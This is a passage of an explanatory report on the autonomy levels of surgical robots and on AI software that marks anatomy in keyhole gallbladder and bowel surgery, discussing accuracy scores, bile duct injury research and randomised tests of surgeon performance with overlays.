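# Autonomous surgical robots and AI image recognition in surgery: the case for and against human-only decisions

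## Who decides what in an operation

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments in or on a patient's body. Many are used in keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with long, thin instruments and watches the operation on a screen. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, date the start of autonomous surgery to 1991, when a machine named PROBOT operated on the prostate. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the US, cleared its first surgical robot, a device for positioning the camera, according to Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The most successful system, the da Vinci, followed around the turn of the century. By 2022 hospitals had installed almost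 7,000 da Vinci systems and surgeons had used them in over 10 million procedures, according to Nagy and Haidegger (2022) in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*.

More recently, companies and research groups have developed software that interprets surgical video, and robots that carry out parts of an operation without a person controlling them. Surgeons, engineers, regulators and ethicists disagree about which decisions in an operation a person should always make. Some of that disagreement arises because people use the word "robot" loosely.

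### Teleoperation, anatomy recognition and autonomy

In teleoperation, a surgeon controls each movement of a robot from a console, and the robot makes no decisions. The da Vinci works this way. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says that such a device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The console usually stands near the patient, but it can be farther away. In October 2026, a Florida surgeon removed the prostate of a man who was in another hospital 35 miles away. This was the first reported robotic telesurgery in the United States, according to WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026). Distance adds the risk of a delayed or broken signal, but the surgeon still makes the decisions.

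Anatomy recognition software finds organs, ducts, vessels or nerves in the surgical video and usually shows them as a coloured overlay. It moves no instruments, and it affects the patient only by influencing what the surgeon believes about the tissue on the screen. Official language sometimes blurs the distinction between this kind of software and autonomous devices. In undated slides, the FDA defines autonomous medical devices as those that perform tasks or make decisions with little or no human intervention, but its examples include imaging systems that help to identify abnormalities.

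Autonomy here means the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a human command for each one. It does not require AI in the modern sense. The TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip surgery, mills bone by itself while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues list no machine learning in it. They also argue that such machines no longer fit the FDA's idea of devices that a surgeon continuously controls.

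News coverage from July 2026 shows how easily readers can lose track of these distinctions. The University of California San Diego announced that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders in two operations on live pigs. A New York Sun headline described the surgeries as performed "Without Doctors Present", though the line beneath it explained that human surgeons had controlled the robots' movements remotely (Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*). El Tabloide's *Por primera vez, robots humanoides realizan una cirugía en un cerdo vivo* reports that two robots did the second operation autonomously. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti. Teleoperace obešla limity jemné motoriky* gives a fuller account, in which a senior surgeon sat at a console a few metres from the animal, the robot copied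 each movement of his hands, and a second doctor assisted at the table. The robot's cheap, general-purpose body was new, but the surgeon made the decisions, as with the da Vinci.

### Four functions in one decision

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, divides a decision into four functions in IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment with some degree of autonomy. As Nagy and Haidegger describe the report, someone or something must generate options, select one, execute it and monitor the result.

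In gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon closes the cystic duct with clips and cuts it so that the gallbladder can come away. The cystic duct is a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

Generating options means working out what one could do next. The surgeon could clip a duct at one point or slightly nearer the gallbladder, clear away more tissue first, or switch from keyhole to open surgery. Selecting means choosing one of these. The most serious error in the operation happens at this step, because a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct may place a clip perfectly on the wrong one. Executing means bringing the jaws of the clip applier around the duct and closing them. Monitoring means checking that the clip spans the whole duct, that it has caught nothing else and that no bile leaks. If the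 check fails, the surgeon needs new options and the cycle starts again.

With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon performs all four functions, and the machine only transmits the hand movements of the third. Anatomy recognition software contributes to the first function by colouring one tube as the cystic duct, and perhaps to the last. The surgeon still selects and clips, but the overlay can influence the selection considerably, since a surgeon who sees one tube in bright green may never seriously consider that the software has coloured the wrong one.

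Autonomous systems take over execution, so dividing decisions between surgeon and machine needs more care. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, propose an assistant that would generate options, watch the tissue and carry out limited movements, with the surgeon able to override it at any moment. The surgeon would choose the task, and the system would choose only among small movements within limits approved beforehand. For example, the surgeon would order a clip at a specific point on the duct, and the system would choose the angle of approach. Whether the surgeon has then made the whole decision depends on whether the choice of angle counts as part of it.

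Lee and colleagues criticize the four functions, objecting that the technical report covers only technical measures and neglects how surgeon and robot work together, which affects the safety of both surgeon and patient. This is a fair objection to using the report as a basis for regulation. But the four functions are still better than a single label such as "autonomous" for identifying who makes a decision.

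### The scale from level 0 to level 5

Most writers use a single label, a level from 0 to 5. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) credits the scale to Yang and colleagues. The table follows the version that Lee and colleagues applied to cleared devices, with level 0 added. The level 2 example comes from *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026).

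| Level | Name | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing beyond what the hand does | Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Transmits, steadies or constrains the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out one preprogrammed task under supervision | A dental robot that drills the hole for an implant |
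| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Also draws up the plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves | The TSolution One, milling bone |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes the choices in a procedure, under supervision | No cleared robot, on Lee and colleagues' count |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs the operation with no human involved | None |

Dental robots illustrate the difference between level 1 and level 2. In a level 1 system, the dentist holds the drill while the robotic arm keeps it on course. In a level 2 system, the arm drills and the dentist supervises. Nagy and Haidegger explain that at level 2 the surgeon has to notice when something goes wrong and deal with it. From level 3 onwards, the system itself must recognise an unexpected event and either solve the problem or hand control back in time.

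Writers apply the scale differently. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. It also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) reserves level 4 for systems that perform complete procedures with minimal human intervention, which would exclude bone milling. Both sides agree that the surgeon approves a plan and the machine executes it, but they differ over whether executing the plan or selecting it should count for more.

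A level of autonomy also doesn't show how difficult the task is. A robot that moves pegs around a training board without help is highly autonomous, though its task is trivial. Nagy and Haidegger therefore rate the complexity of the task and of the surroundings separately, and they place stopping acute bleeding near the top. Lee and colleagues also caution that risk depends on the procedure.

In late 2026 surgeons control most of the robots in hospitals, and firms are still releasing surgeon-controlled systems. On 17 November Medtronic (2026) announced US clearance of its console-driven Hugo system for general surgery, including gallbladder removal. Autonomous surgery remains "largely confined to academic research" (Kilmer and colleagues). This is especially true for soft tissue, which shifts and deforms as the robot cuts. The 32 studies of autonomous assistants reviewed in *Human-Robot collaboration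 in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) used artificial models, computer simulation or tissue outside the body. In September the FDA issued draft guidance on robotically assisted devices (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It scheduled a separate workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

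### Three versions of human-only decisions

People who call for human-only decisions in surgery may mean any of three rules. The strictest is the no-AI rule, under which the surgeon decides without any AI advice, so the green overlay on the duct is ruled out. Under the human-decides rule, AI may advise but a surgeon makes every choice. This allows the overlay but not a robot that picks which tube to clip. The loosest is the human-veto rule, which lets the machine choose and act while a surgeon watches and can stop it.

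An argument for one of these rules may not support another, and may even weaken the case for it. Automation bias, for example, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. If surgeons clip whatever the overlay colours green, that is a reason to remove the overlay, which supports the no-AI rule. It is a poor reason for the human-decides rule, which relies on the surgeon to recognise bad advice. It also weakens the case for the human-veto rule, since a surgeon who trusts the machine too much will press the stop button too late.

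Responsibility provides a different argument. If a patient is entitled to have a person answer for each choice made during the operation, the human-decides rule is better than the human-veto rule in this respect, because a machine may have chosen which tube to clip under the human-veto rule. This argument does not support the no-AI rule, because a surgeon who looks at an overlay and then places the clip has made the choice, just as a surgeon who consults a scan has.

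Unexpected problems, such as sudden bleeding or unusual anatomy, are a reason to keep a surgeon in attendance. A veto may be enough if the surgeon can see the trouble in time, but for some tasks that is doubtful. Kilmer and colleagues point out that errors in clipping or stitching are visible, whereas a cut that strays into a tumour often goes unnoticed until the pathology results arrive hours or days later. When their experimental robot removed eight tumours from gel models of kidneys, a person checked each updated cutting plan before the robot carried it out, which was a much stronger safeguard than watching the cuts would have been.

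The same caution applies to arguments against the rules. If a trial showed that surgeons injure fewer bile ducts when they use an AI overlay, the no-AI rule would be hard to defend for that operation, but the result would provide almost no evidence on whether a robot should place the clip.

The rules do not correspond exactly to the levels either. A bone-milling robot without machine learning is at level 3, and a supporter of the no-AI rule would have to say whether its planning software counts as AI advice. The human-decides rule is also ambiguous, because "every choice" could mean every plan, every clip or every change of angle. The rule permits considerable autonomy if it covers only plans, but little beyond teleoperation if it covers every change of angle.

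### How researchers score anatomy recognition

Much of the evidence on AI advice consists of accuracy scores, and four of these scores appear repeatedly. Suppose experts have marked 100 of a video frame's 1,000 pixels as duct. The system marks 120, and 80 of those match the experts' pixels. It has missed 20 pixels of duct and wrongly marked 40 others.

In this example, sensitivity is the share of duct pixels that the system marks, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-duct pixels that it leaves unmarked, which is 860 out of 900, or about 0.96. Specificity also depends on how much background is in the frame. If the frame had 10,000 pixels and the system made the same errors, specificity would rise above 0.99 with no improvement in the overlay.

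The other two scores ignore the background and measure only how far the two marked areas overlap. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match):

- The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas: 2 × 80 / (100 + 120) = 0.73.
- IoU, short for intersection over union, is the overlap divided by the total area that either party marked: 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 0.57.

An imperfect overlay always has a higher Dice score than IoU, unless there is no overlap at all, so readers should not compare one team's Dice with another team's IoU. Researchers may also compute sensitivity and specificity for whole structures instead of pixels. The frame above could then count as a duct found, and the result would not include the 40 stray pixels.

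Where those 40 pixels lie matters more to the patient than how many there are. They might form a thin rim along the cystic duct, which would do little harm, or a patch on the main bile duct, just where a surgeon could place a clip. All four pixel scores would be the same in both cases. The scores also measure only agreement with the experts' markings, so a system that repeats the experts' misreading of the anatomy scores well.

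## AI that marks anatomy in gallbladder surgery

The case for anatomy recognition software is strongest in laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The operation is very common. Surgeons in Japan alone performed 118,825 in 2023, according to Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*. Its most feared complication, injury to the main bile duct, usually starts when the surgeon misidentifies anatomy on the screen, and software can analyse the same picture.

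Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of major injuries at about 0.15 to 0.36%, or between one in 670 and one in 280 operations. Estimates that include milder injuries and bile leaks run from 0.4 to 1.5%. An injured patient can develop sepsis, narrowed ducts or liver damage, may need several more procedures, and has a higher risk of death.

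### How surgeons cut the wrong duct

In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, the best-known study of why these injuries happen, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 major injuries. They used operative notes, X-rays, records of the repair operations and, in 22 cases, unedited video. They attributed 97% of the injuries to misperception and 3% to poor technique.

The study's definition of misperception was broad. It included surgeons who deliberately cut one duct thinking it was another, and surgeons who damaged a duct they couldn't see while believing they were at a safe distance. Software that labels visible structures might help prevent the deliberate cuts, but it would do less for a duct buried in inflamed tissue. The cases were also not a random sample, since other hospitals had referred the patients to the authors. Even so, in 61% of the 252 cases the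 surgeon had mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, cut it on purpose and removed part of it.

The 13 videos of this mistake are very similar. Connective tissue holds the neck of the gallbladder against the main bile duct and hides the cystic duct. When someone pulls on the gallbladder, the main bile duct stands out and seems to run straight into it, as the surgeon expects the cystic duct to. In six videos the pull was towards the patient's head instead of to the side, which lined up the two ducts and strengthened the illusion. The surgeon then strips the tissue from the main bile duct, which begins to move with the gallbladder. This makes it look even more like the cystic duct, and the surgeon clips and cuts it.

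As the surgeon then frees the gallbladder from the liver, the upper part of the same duct comes into view. The surgeon mistakes it for scar tissue or an extra duct and cuts it too, so a piece of the main bile duct comes out with the gallbladder. In 75% of the 252 operations, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage.

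Many of these surgeons already had the information they needed. In 60 of the operations, the surgeon had taken a routine X-ray of the bile ducts after injecting dye. Way and colleagues found that 43 of these images showed the injury, and the surgeons had read only nine of the 43 correctly. Surgeons who already suspected an injury and took an X-ray to look for it found it in 17 of 18 cases.

An overlay is easier to read than an X-ray because it labels the structure directly, but a surgeon who feels certain could still explain away a coloured label, as these surgeons explained away ducts that did not fill with dye. This is a problem for the human-decides rule because the surgeons who most need correction may be the least inclined to accept it.

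### The critical view of safety

Surgeons already have a method for breaking the illusion. Before clipping or cutting either structure, they should obtain the critical view of safety, which has three requirements:

1. Clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver and the underside of the liver.
2. Separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface it was lying on, the cystic plate, becomes visible.
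3. Check that two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. These should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

Clearing this area removes the tissue that hides the cystic duct. It can also help the surgeon notice that a supposed cystic duct continues past the gallbladder towards the liver, which means it is the main bile duct. Severe inflammation can make the view dangerous or impossible to obtain. The surgeon may then remove only part of the gallbladder or switch to open surgery.

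Surgeons often believe that they have obtained the view when they haven't. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, had three experts review videos of 279 operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv. By majority vote, the experts judged that the surgeons had not obtained the view in 72 of them. In 59 of those 72, the surgeons had written in their notes that they had.

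The hospital also used a commercial AI system from the company Theator, which detected the view in only ten of the 72 operations where the experts did not see it. However, it missed the view in 63 of the 207 operations where they did. The software and the notes each matched the experts in 206 of the 279 operations, or 73.8%, but most of the notes' errors were in recording a view that the experts did not see. For a safety check the software's errors are preferable, since an unnecessary second look does less harm than false reassurance. The experts were unanimous in only about 75% of cases, though, so the standard for judging the software is uncertain.

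### Training software to mark safe and dangerous areas

Checking the view comes late in the dissection. Other software is meant to guide the surgeon earlier by colouring areas of the picture. Most of it uses segmentation, in which a neural network labels every pixel of a video frame.

To train such a network, surgeons draw outlines on many frames. The network then estimates how likely each pixel is to lie inside an outline. At first these estimates are close to guesses. A training program measures how far they differ from the surgeons' outlines, changes the network's internal settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over all the frames many times. The researchers then test the network on frames they kept out of training.

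Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, used this method to build the system later known as GoNoGoNet. They worked from 2,627 frames from 290 videos, which came from 153 surgeons in 37 countries. The frames showed the anatomy before the surgeon clipped or cut the duct and artery, according to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Three surgeons marked the frames, and a fourth, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed their markings.

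The surgeons marked a safe or "Go" zone and a danger or "No-Go" zone. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) defines the Go zone as the part of the hepatocystic triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder, where dissection is unlikely to cause a major injury. The No-Go zone lies deeper in the triangle and includes the tissue around the main bile duct. Some tissue belongs to neither zone.

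These labels record a surgeon's opinion about where it is safe to work, whereas a label such as "liver" records what the tissue is. The network will learn any misreading the experts make. Sonoda and colleagues used a partial remedy for their own system at Keio University in Tokyo. When they marked frames from before the dissection, they located the junction of the gallbladder and cystic duct with the help of later images, taken after the surgeon had exposed it. Their labels therefore contained information the surgeon did not yet have when the earlier frames were recorded.

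### GoNoGoNet's scores

Madani's team tested GoNoGoNet by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained the system on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*. They collected 47 frames from 25 new videos by nine surgeons in three countries, and compared the system's markings with the consensus of six outside experts. The F1 score in the table is the same as the Dice score.

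| | Safe zone, internal test | Safe zone, external test | Danger zone, internal test | Danger zone, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The system identified the danger zone well. It found only about half of the safe zone that the experts had marked, yet its accuracy for that zone was 92%. Accuracy was high because it counts every correctly labelled pixel, and most of the picture lies outside the safe zone.

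The published averages can be converted into approximate counts for a frame of 1,000 pixels. About 110 pixels would belong to the experts' safe zone, of which the system would mark 57 and miss 53. Of the other 890, it would correctly leave 863 unmarked and wrongly mark 27. It would therefore be right about 57 + 863 = 920 pixels, an accuracy of 0.92, although its sensitivity is only 57 / 110 = 0.52. A program that never marked anything would have an accuracy of 0.89, because 890 of the 1,000 pixels are outside the safe zone.

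The 27 wrongly marked pixels are probably a more serious problem than the missed half of the safe zone, since a surgeon who keeps to a smaller marked area would still be working in safe tissue. They make up nearly a third of the 84 pixels that the system coloured as safe. Some would lie in tissue that the experts assigned to neither zone, but others could lie in the danger zone, and the averages don't show how many. The system also left a fifth of the danger zone unmarked.

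A system that finds more of the safe zone can also wrongly mark more tissue as safe. Corallino and colleagues list a later system by Protserov's team that found 82% of the safe zone marked by experts, but only 48% of the area it marked as safe was within that zone. Its F1 score of 0.57 was almost the same as GoNoGoNet's in the external test, although its errors would affect a surgeon differently.

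In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) used GoNoGoNet to compare 11 videos of operations with a bile duct injury to 11 without one. In the injury videos, more of the surgeons' instrument contacts fell outside the zone the system marked as safe. This suggests that the zones are related to real danger.

The comparison doesn't show that the overlay would have prevented the injuries. Cosma and colleagues point out that the contacts that caused harm were spread across the danger zone, the unmarked tissue and the safe zone, so in some cases the system would have coloured the site of the injury as safe. Operations that end in injury may also be more difficult from the start, and difficult anatomy could lead to both dissection in the wrong place and the injury itself. And since the operating surgeons never saw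 the overlay, the comparison can't show whether they would have operated differently with it.

### A duct detector that almost always finds a duct

High accuracy can be misleading for whole structures as well as for pixels. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector developed from 113 operations in which patients had received indocyanine green, a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. In a test on short video clips, its sensitivity for the main bile duct was 99.36% and its accuracy 94.39%, but its specificity was only 19.35%. They worked back from these percentages to the underlying counts:

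| | Duct present | Duct absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reported a duct | 465 | 25 |
| Detector reported no duct | 3 | 6 |

The duct was present in 468 clips, and the detector found it in 465 of them (99.36%). It was absent from 31 clips, and the detector correctly reported its absence in only six (19.35%). Overall, the detector was right in 471 of 499 clips, just three more than a program that reported a duct in every clip would have been. If half of the clips had lacked the duct, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of about 59%.

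How much a false report matters depends on what the surgeon does with it. If the detector labels a harmless band of tissue as the main bile duct, the surgeon may just avoid that tissue, mainly losing some time and some trust in the software. But the false label could also lead the surgeon to believe that the main bile duct is safely out of the way, and so to conclude that the tube between the jaws of the clip applier must be the cystic duct. The software is supposed to prevent this mistake, and its high sensitivity does not measure the risk of causing it.

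### Loss of performance in new hospitals

GoNoGoNet may have scored lower in the external test because the videos were new, because different experts decided what counted as safe, or both. The scores alone can't separate these causes, but other systems have also done worse outside the place where researchers developed them. EndoDigest is a program that finds the moment when the surgeon divides the cystic duct, then extracts a short clip for checking the critical view. Cosma and colleagues report that 91% of its clips were good enough for this in the first test, but only 75% in a later test at four centres. Its average error in locating the moment roughly doubled, from 63 to 124 seconds.

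Cameras, lighting, surgical technique and the mix of patients vary between hospitals, so a network may learn features specific to one hospital's images. Some ways of testing don't reveal this. One segmentation model in the review reached an average IoU of 0.96 when its developers randomly divided a public collection of images into training and test sets. Frames taken moments apart in the same operation are nearly identical, so many test images may have had a close copy in the training set. Keeping all the frames from one operation in the same set avoids this problem. When the developers tried the model on images from outside the collection, it missed substantial amounts of anatomy.

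Most systems have not got much further than such tests. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 tested software only offline or on data from the original source. Eight tested it on data from other centres or later periods, six tried it live in operating rooms, and one followed its use after introduction. Several of the 39 came from the same few research groups, so they provide less independent confirmation than 39 studies from separate groups would.

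Developers often leave difficult patients out as well. The Keio team excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation and trained on frames in which the anatomy was clearly identifiable. This makes it hard to predict how such software would perform when a surgeon most wants help. However, the classic mistake can also happen without an inflamed gallbladder. In the videos that Way and colleagues studied, something other than heavy inflammation concealed the cystic duct. Operations that look easy but involve an unusual arrangement of ducts may test the software better than bloody ones, but they will be very rare in collections of ordinary operations.

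Small numbers also make some live results look better than they are. One program that assessed the critical view during 40 planned operations agreed with the surgeons in 33 of the 34 cases where they reported the view and in all six where they didn't. Those six cases give a specificity of 100%, but with so few, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 54%.

### What surgeons do with an overlay

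An imperfect overlay can still be useful if surgeons make better choices with it. Sonoda and colleagues tested this at Keio with ten trainee surgeons, most of whom had already performed dozens of these operations. Their system marks an alert zone, which is the tissue below a line between landmarks. Under a widely used guideline, surgeons should stay above that line. The trainees watched ten-second clips that stopped just before the first incision, then judged whether an incision point was safe. Each trainee saw five cases without the overlay and five with it. Correct answers rose from 29 out of 50 (58%) to 45 out of 50 (90%). In a separate test on recognising the surface of the gallbladder, they rose from 70% to 92%.

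These improvements are large but hard to interpret. All the trainees in the pilot saw the plain videos first and the marked ones afterwards, so some of the gain could come from practice. The overlay showed the zone that the guideline tells surgeons to avoid, and the questions were about safe incision under the same guideline. The test may therefore have largely measured whether trainees could follow a line on a screen. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For the incision test before assistance, the results section gives 58% correct, but the discussion gives 64%.

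The check that the team calls external validation also used no videos from other hospitals. A surgeon who hadn't worked on the system marked the same ten test videos, and the system's IoU barely changed (0.706 for the alert zone, against 0.703 with the developer's markings). This shows that the two surgeons agreed closely about the anatomy, but not that the system would work elsewhere.

Sonoda's team displays the alert zone in green, whereas GoNoGoNet uses green for tissue that is safe to cut. This could confuse a surgeon who trained on one system and moved to a hospital that uses the other.

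Another experiment, by Endo's team, gives a better idea of the possible harm. Surnames aside, beginner and expert surgeons marked anatomical structures on recorded video and could change their answers after seeing an AI overlay. They changed 26.9% of their answers, and assessors judged 70% of those changes to be safer. Out of every 100 answers, about 19 became safer and eight changed without becoming safer. Some of those eight changes may have made no difference, and others may have been for the worse, possibly in part because of automation bias. The overall effect was favourable, but cutting the main bile duct is a rare and severe injury, so the average is less informative than the few answers that would have led to it.

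Software can also influence surgeons without displaying anything during the operation. In a randomised study of 18 surgeons, Wu's team used AI to give feedback on recordings of the surgeons' operations. Corallino and colleagues report that surgeons who received this feedback went from obtaining the critical view in 11% of operations to 78%, a significant improvement compared with surgeons who studied on their own. Even a supporter of the no-AI rule could accept this kind of help, because the surgeon receives no AI advice while operating. A wrong assessment also does less damage after the operation, when a colleague can check the video, than in the seconds before a cut.

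### Why nobody has shown a fall in injuries

Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and found no study in which AI reduced bile duct injuries or improved any other patient outcome. No trial had randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to operations with or without AI and compared clinical outcomes. This is only weak evidence that the software doesn't work, because a trial would have to be enormous to detect a benefit.

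Suppose that injuries occur in 0.3% of operations and that an overlay would halve this to 0.15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want at least an 80% chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting a real effect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula correspond to these choices, and p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

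With p₁ = 0.003 and p₂ = 0.0015, this becomes 7.84 × 0.00449 / 0.00000225, or about 16,000 patients in each group. The total of 32,000 is more than a quarter of the number of such operations in Japan in 2023. The researchers would expect about 48 injuries in one group and 24 in the other.

Halving the injury rate is also an optimistic assumption. If the overlay prevented only one injury in five, the rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.24%, and a trial would need about 117,000 patients in each group. Randomising whole hospitals instead of individual patients would be easier to organise, but it usually raises the number of patients needed because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Cosma's team suggests combining such designs with patient registries and long-term monitoring.

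Researchers therefore measure outcomes that occur more often. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a randomised trial at two Toronto hospitals, began in September 2025. Surgeons in the AI group see GoNoGoNet's green and red zones during live operations, and text feedback on the three requirements of the critical view. The registry entry gave July 2026 as the completion date but still listed the trial as recruiting, with no results. In France, *Smart intraoperative reminder to implement safety principles in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* began in April 2025 and includes only planned operations.

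The Toronto trial mainly tests whether AI helps surgeons obtain the critical view. University Health Network planned for ten surgeons or fellows and 50 patients. At a major injury rate of 0.3%, the expected number of such injuries among those patients is 0.15. A good result would considerably strengthen the case for the overlay, because it would show surgeons behaving more safely in real operations, but the effect on injuries would still be unknown. Researchers can also study injuries that have already happened, as in a randomised test of another recognition system, EUREKA, with 150 surgeons.

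## A randomised test with 150 surgeons and real injuries

In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) showed surgeons videos, with or without an AI overlay, of operations in which an injury had occurred, and recorded whether the surgeons noticed the injury.

The overlay came from EUREKA, a system made by the Tokyo company Anaut. It grew out of a model that Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues developed for stomach operations (*Automated segmentation by deep learning of loose connective tissue fibers*, 2021). That model marked the soft tissue between organs where a surgeon can dissect safely. Later versions also mark nerves, the pancreas and the ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder. Surgeons injure the ureter in about 0.28 to 1.5% of bowel operations. If nobody notices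 the injury until later, the patient may be left with a narrowed ureter or a damaged kidney.

### The five clips

The researchers used five clips of keyhole bowel operations from two Japanese hospitals, each two to three minutes long. Three of them showed injuries:

- **Routine ureter clip:** The surgeon burned the ureter during an apparently straightforward cancer operation and didn't notice. Doctors discovered the injury two days later, and the patient needed a stent.
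- **Difficult ureter clip:** The tumour seemed to have stuck to or grown into nearby tissue. The surgeon noticed the injury later in the operation and repaired it, but the researchers removed that part from the clip.
- **Pancreas clip:** The surgeon damaged the pancreas while freeing the colon near the spleen. Doctors diagnosed a leak of pancreatic fluid after the operation and treated it with fasting and antibiotics.

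The other two clips showed similar dissections near the ureter and the pancreas, without an injury.

The 150 participants were practising digestive surgeons. The researchers randomly assigned 75 to watch the clips with the overlay and 75 without it, after balancing the groups for experience of bowel surgery. Each surgeon watched each clip once, at normal speed and without rewinding. When they thought an injury had just occurred, they clicked on the video and chose its type from a list. They could report up to three injuries per clip, and add one at the end if they had missed the moment.

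An answer counted as correct if it named the injured organ at any point. The researchers also counted how many surgeons clicked while the injury was happening. Three experts had agreed beforehand on the period when each injury was happening, which was 10 seconds in two clips and 18 seconds in the difficult ureter clip.

### What the surgeons noticed

| Clip and result | With overlay (75) | Without overlay (75) |
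|---|---|---|
| Routine ureter clip: named the ureter | 30 (40.0%) | 17 (22.7%) |
| Routine ureter clip: clicked during the injury | 15 (20.0%) | 4 (5.3%) |
| Difficult ureter clip: named the ureter | 38 (50.7%) | 21 (28.0%) |
| Difficult ureter clip: clicked during the injury | 14 (18.7%) | 3 (4.0%) |
| Pancreas clip: named the pancreas | 58 (77.3%) | 53 (70.7%) |
| Pancreas clip: clicked during the injury | 24 (32.0%) | 24 (32.0%) |
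| No injury near the ureter: reported none | 66 (88.0%) | 68 (90.7%) |
| No injury near the pancreas: reported none | 66 (88.0%) | 60 (80.0%) |

The overlay clearly helped surgeons notice the ureter injuries, and all four differences in the ureter injury clips were statistically significant. Much of the gain came while the injury was happening. In the routine clip, 11 more surgeons clicked during the injury with the overlay than without it, but only two more recognised it at some other point (15 against 13).

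Even so, 45 of the 75 surgeons with the overlay (60%) missed the injury in the routine clip, and 37 missed the one in the difficult clip. In both clips, about four in five did not click while the injury was happening. In the routine clip, the software coloured part of the ureter but not the burned segment, and urine later leaked out just beyond the coloured part.

The pancreas result is inconclusive. The difference of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlay could have helped substantially or done slight harm. It also had less room to help, since most surgeons noticed this injury without it.

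False alarms did not rise significantly with the overlay. In the clip without an injury near the ureter, nine surgeons with the overlay reported an injury, against seven without it. In the clip without an injury near the pancreas, nine did so with the overlay and 15 without it. The overlay coloured only one organ in each clip, and the colour alone could have prompted surgeons to report an injury there. If it had, false alarms should have increased.

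The overlay could still have prompted surgeons in a subtler way. A surgeon who saw that something had gone wrong, but wasn't sure what, might have chosen the coloured organ from the list. The clips without injuries can't rule this out because nothing went wrong in them. Ryu and colleagues also had no comparison group with a hand-drawn highlight or a simple visual cue. They therefore can't tell whether the overlay improved surgeons' understanding of the anatomy or just drew their attention to the right part of the screen, though either could help the patient.

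### Surgeons who did worse with the overlay

Of the 150 surgeons, 53 were certified in keyhole technique by the Japan Society for Endoscopic Surgery. In the pancreas clip, 19 of the 27 certified surgeons with the overlay recognised the injury (70.4%), compared with 22 of the 26 without it (84.6%). The overlay seemed to help uncertified surgeons, as 81.3% of those with it recognised the injury, compared with 63.3% of those without it.

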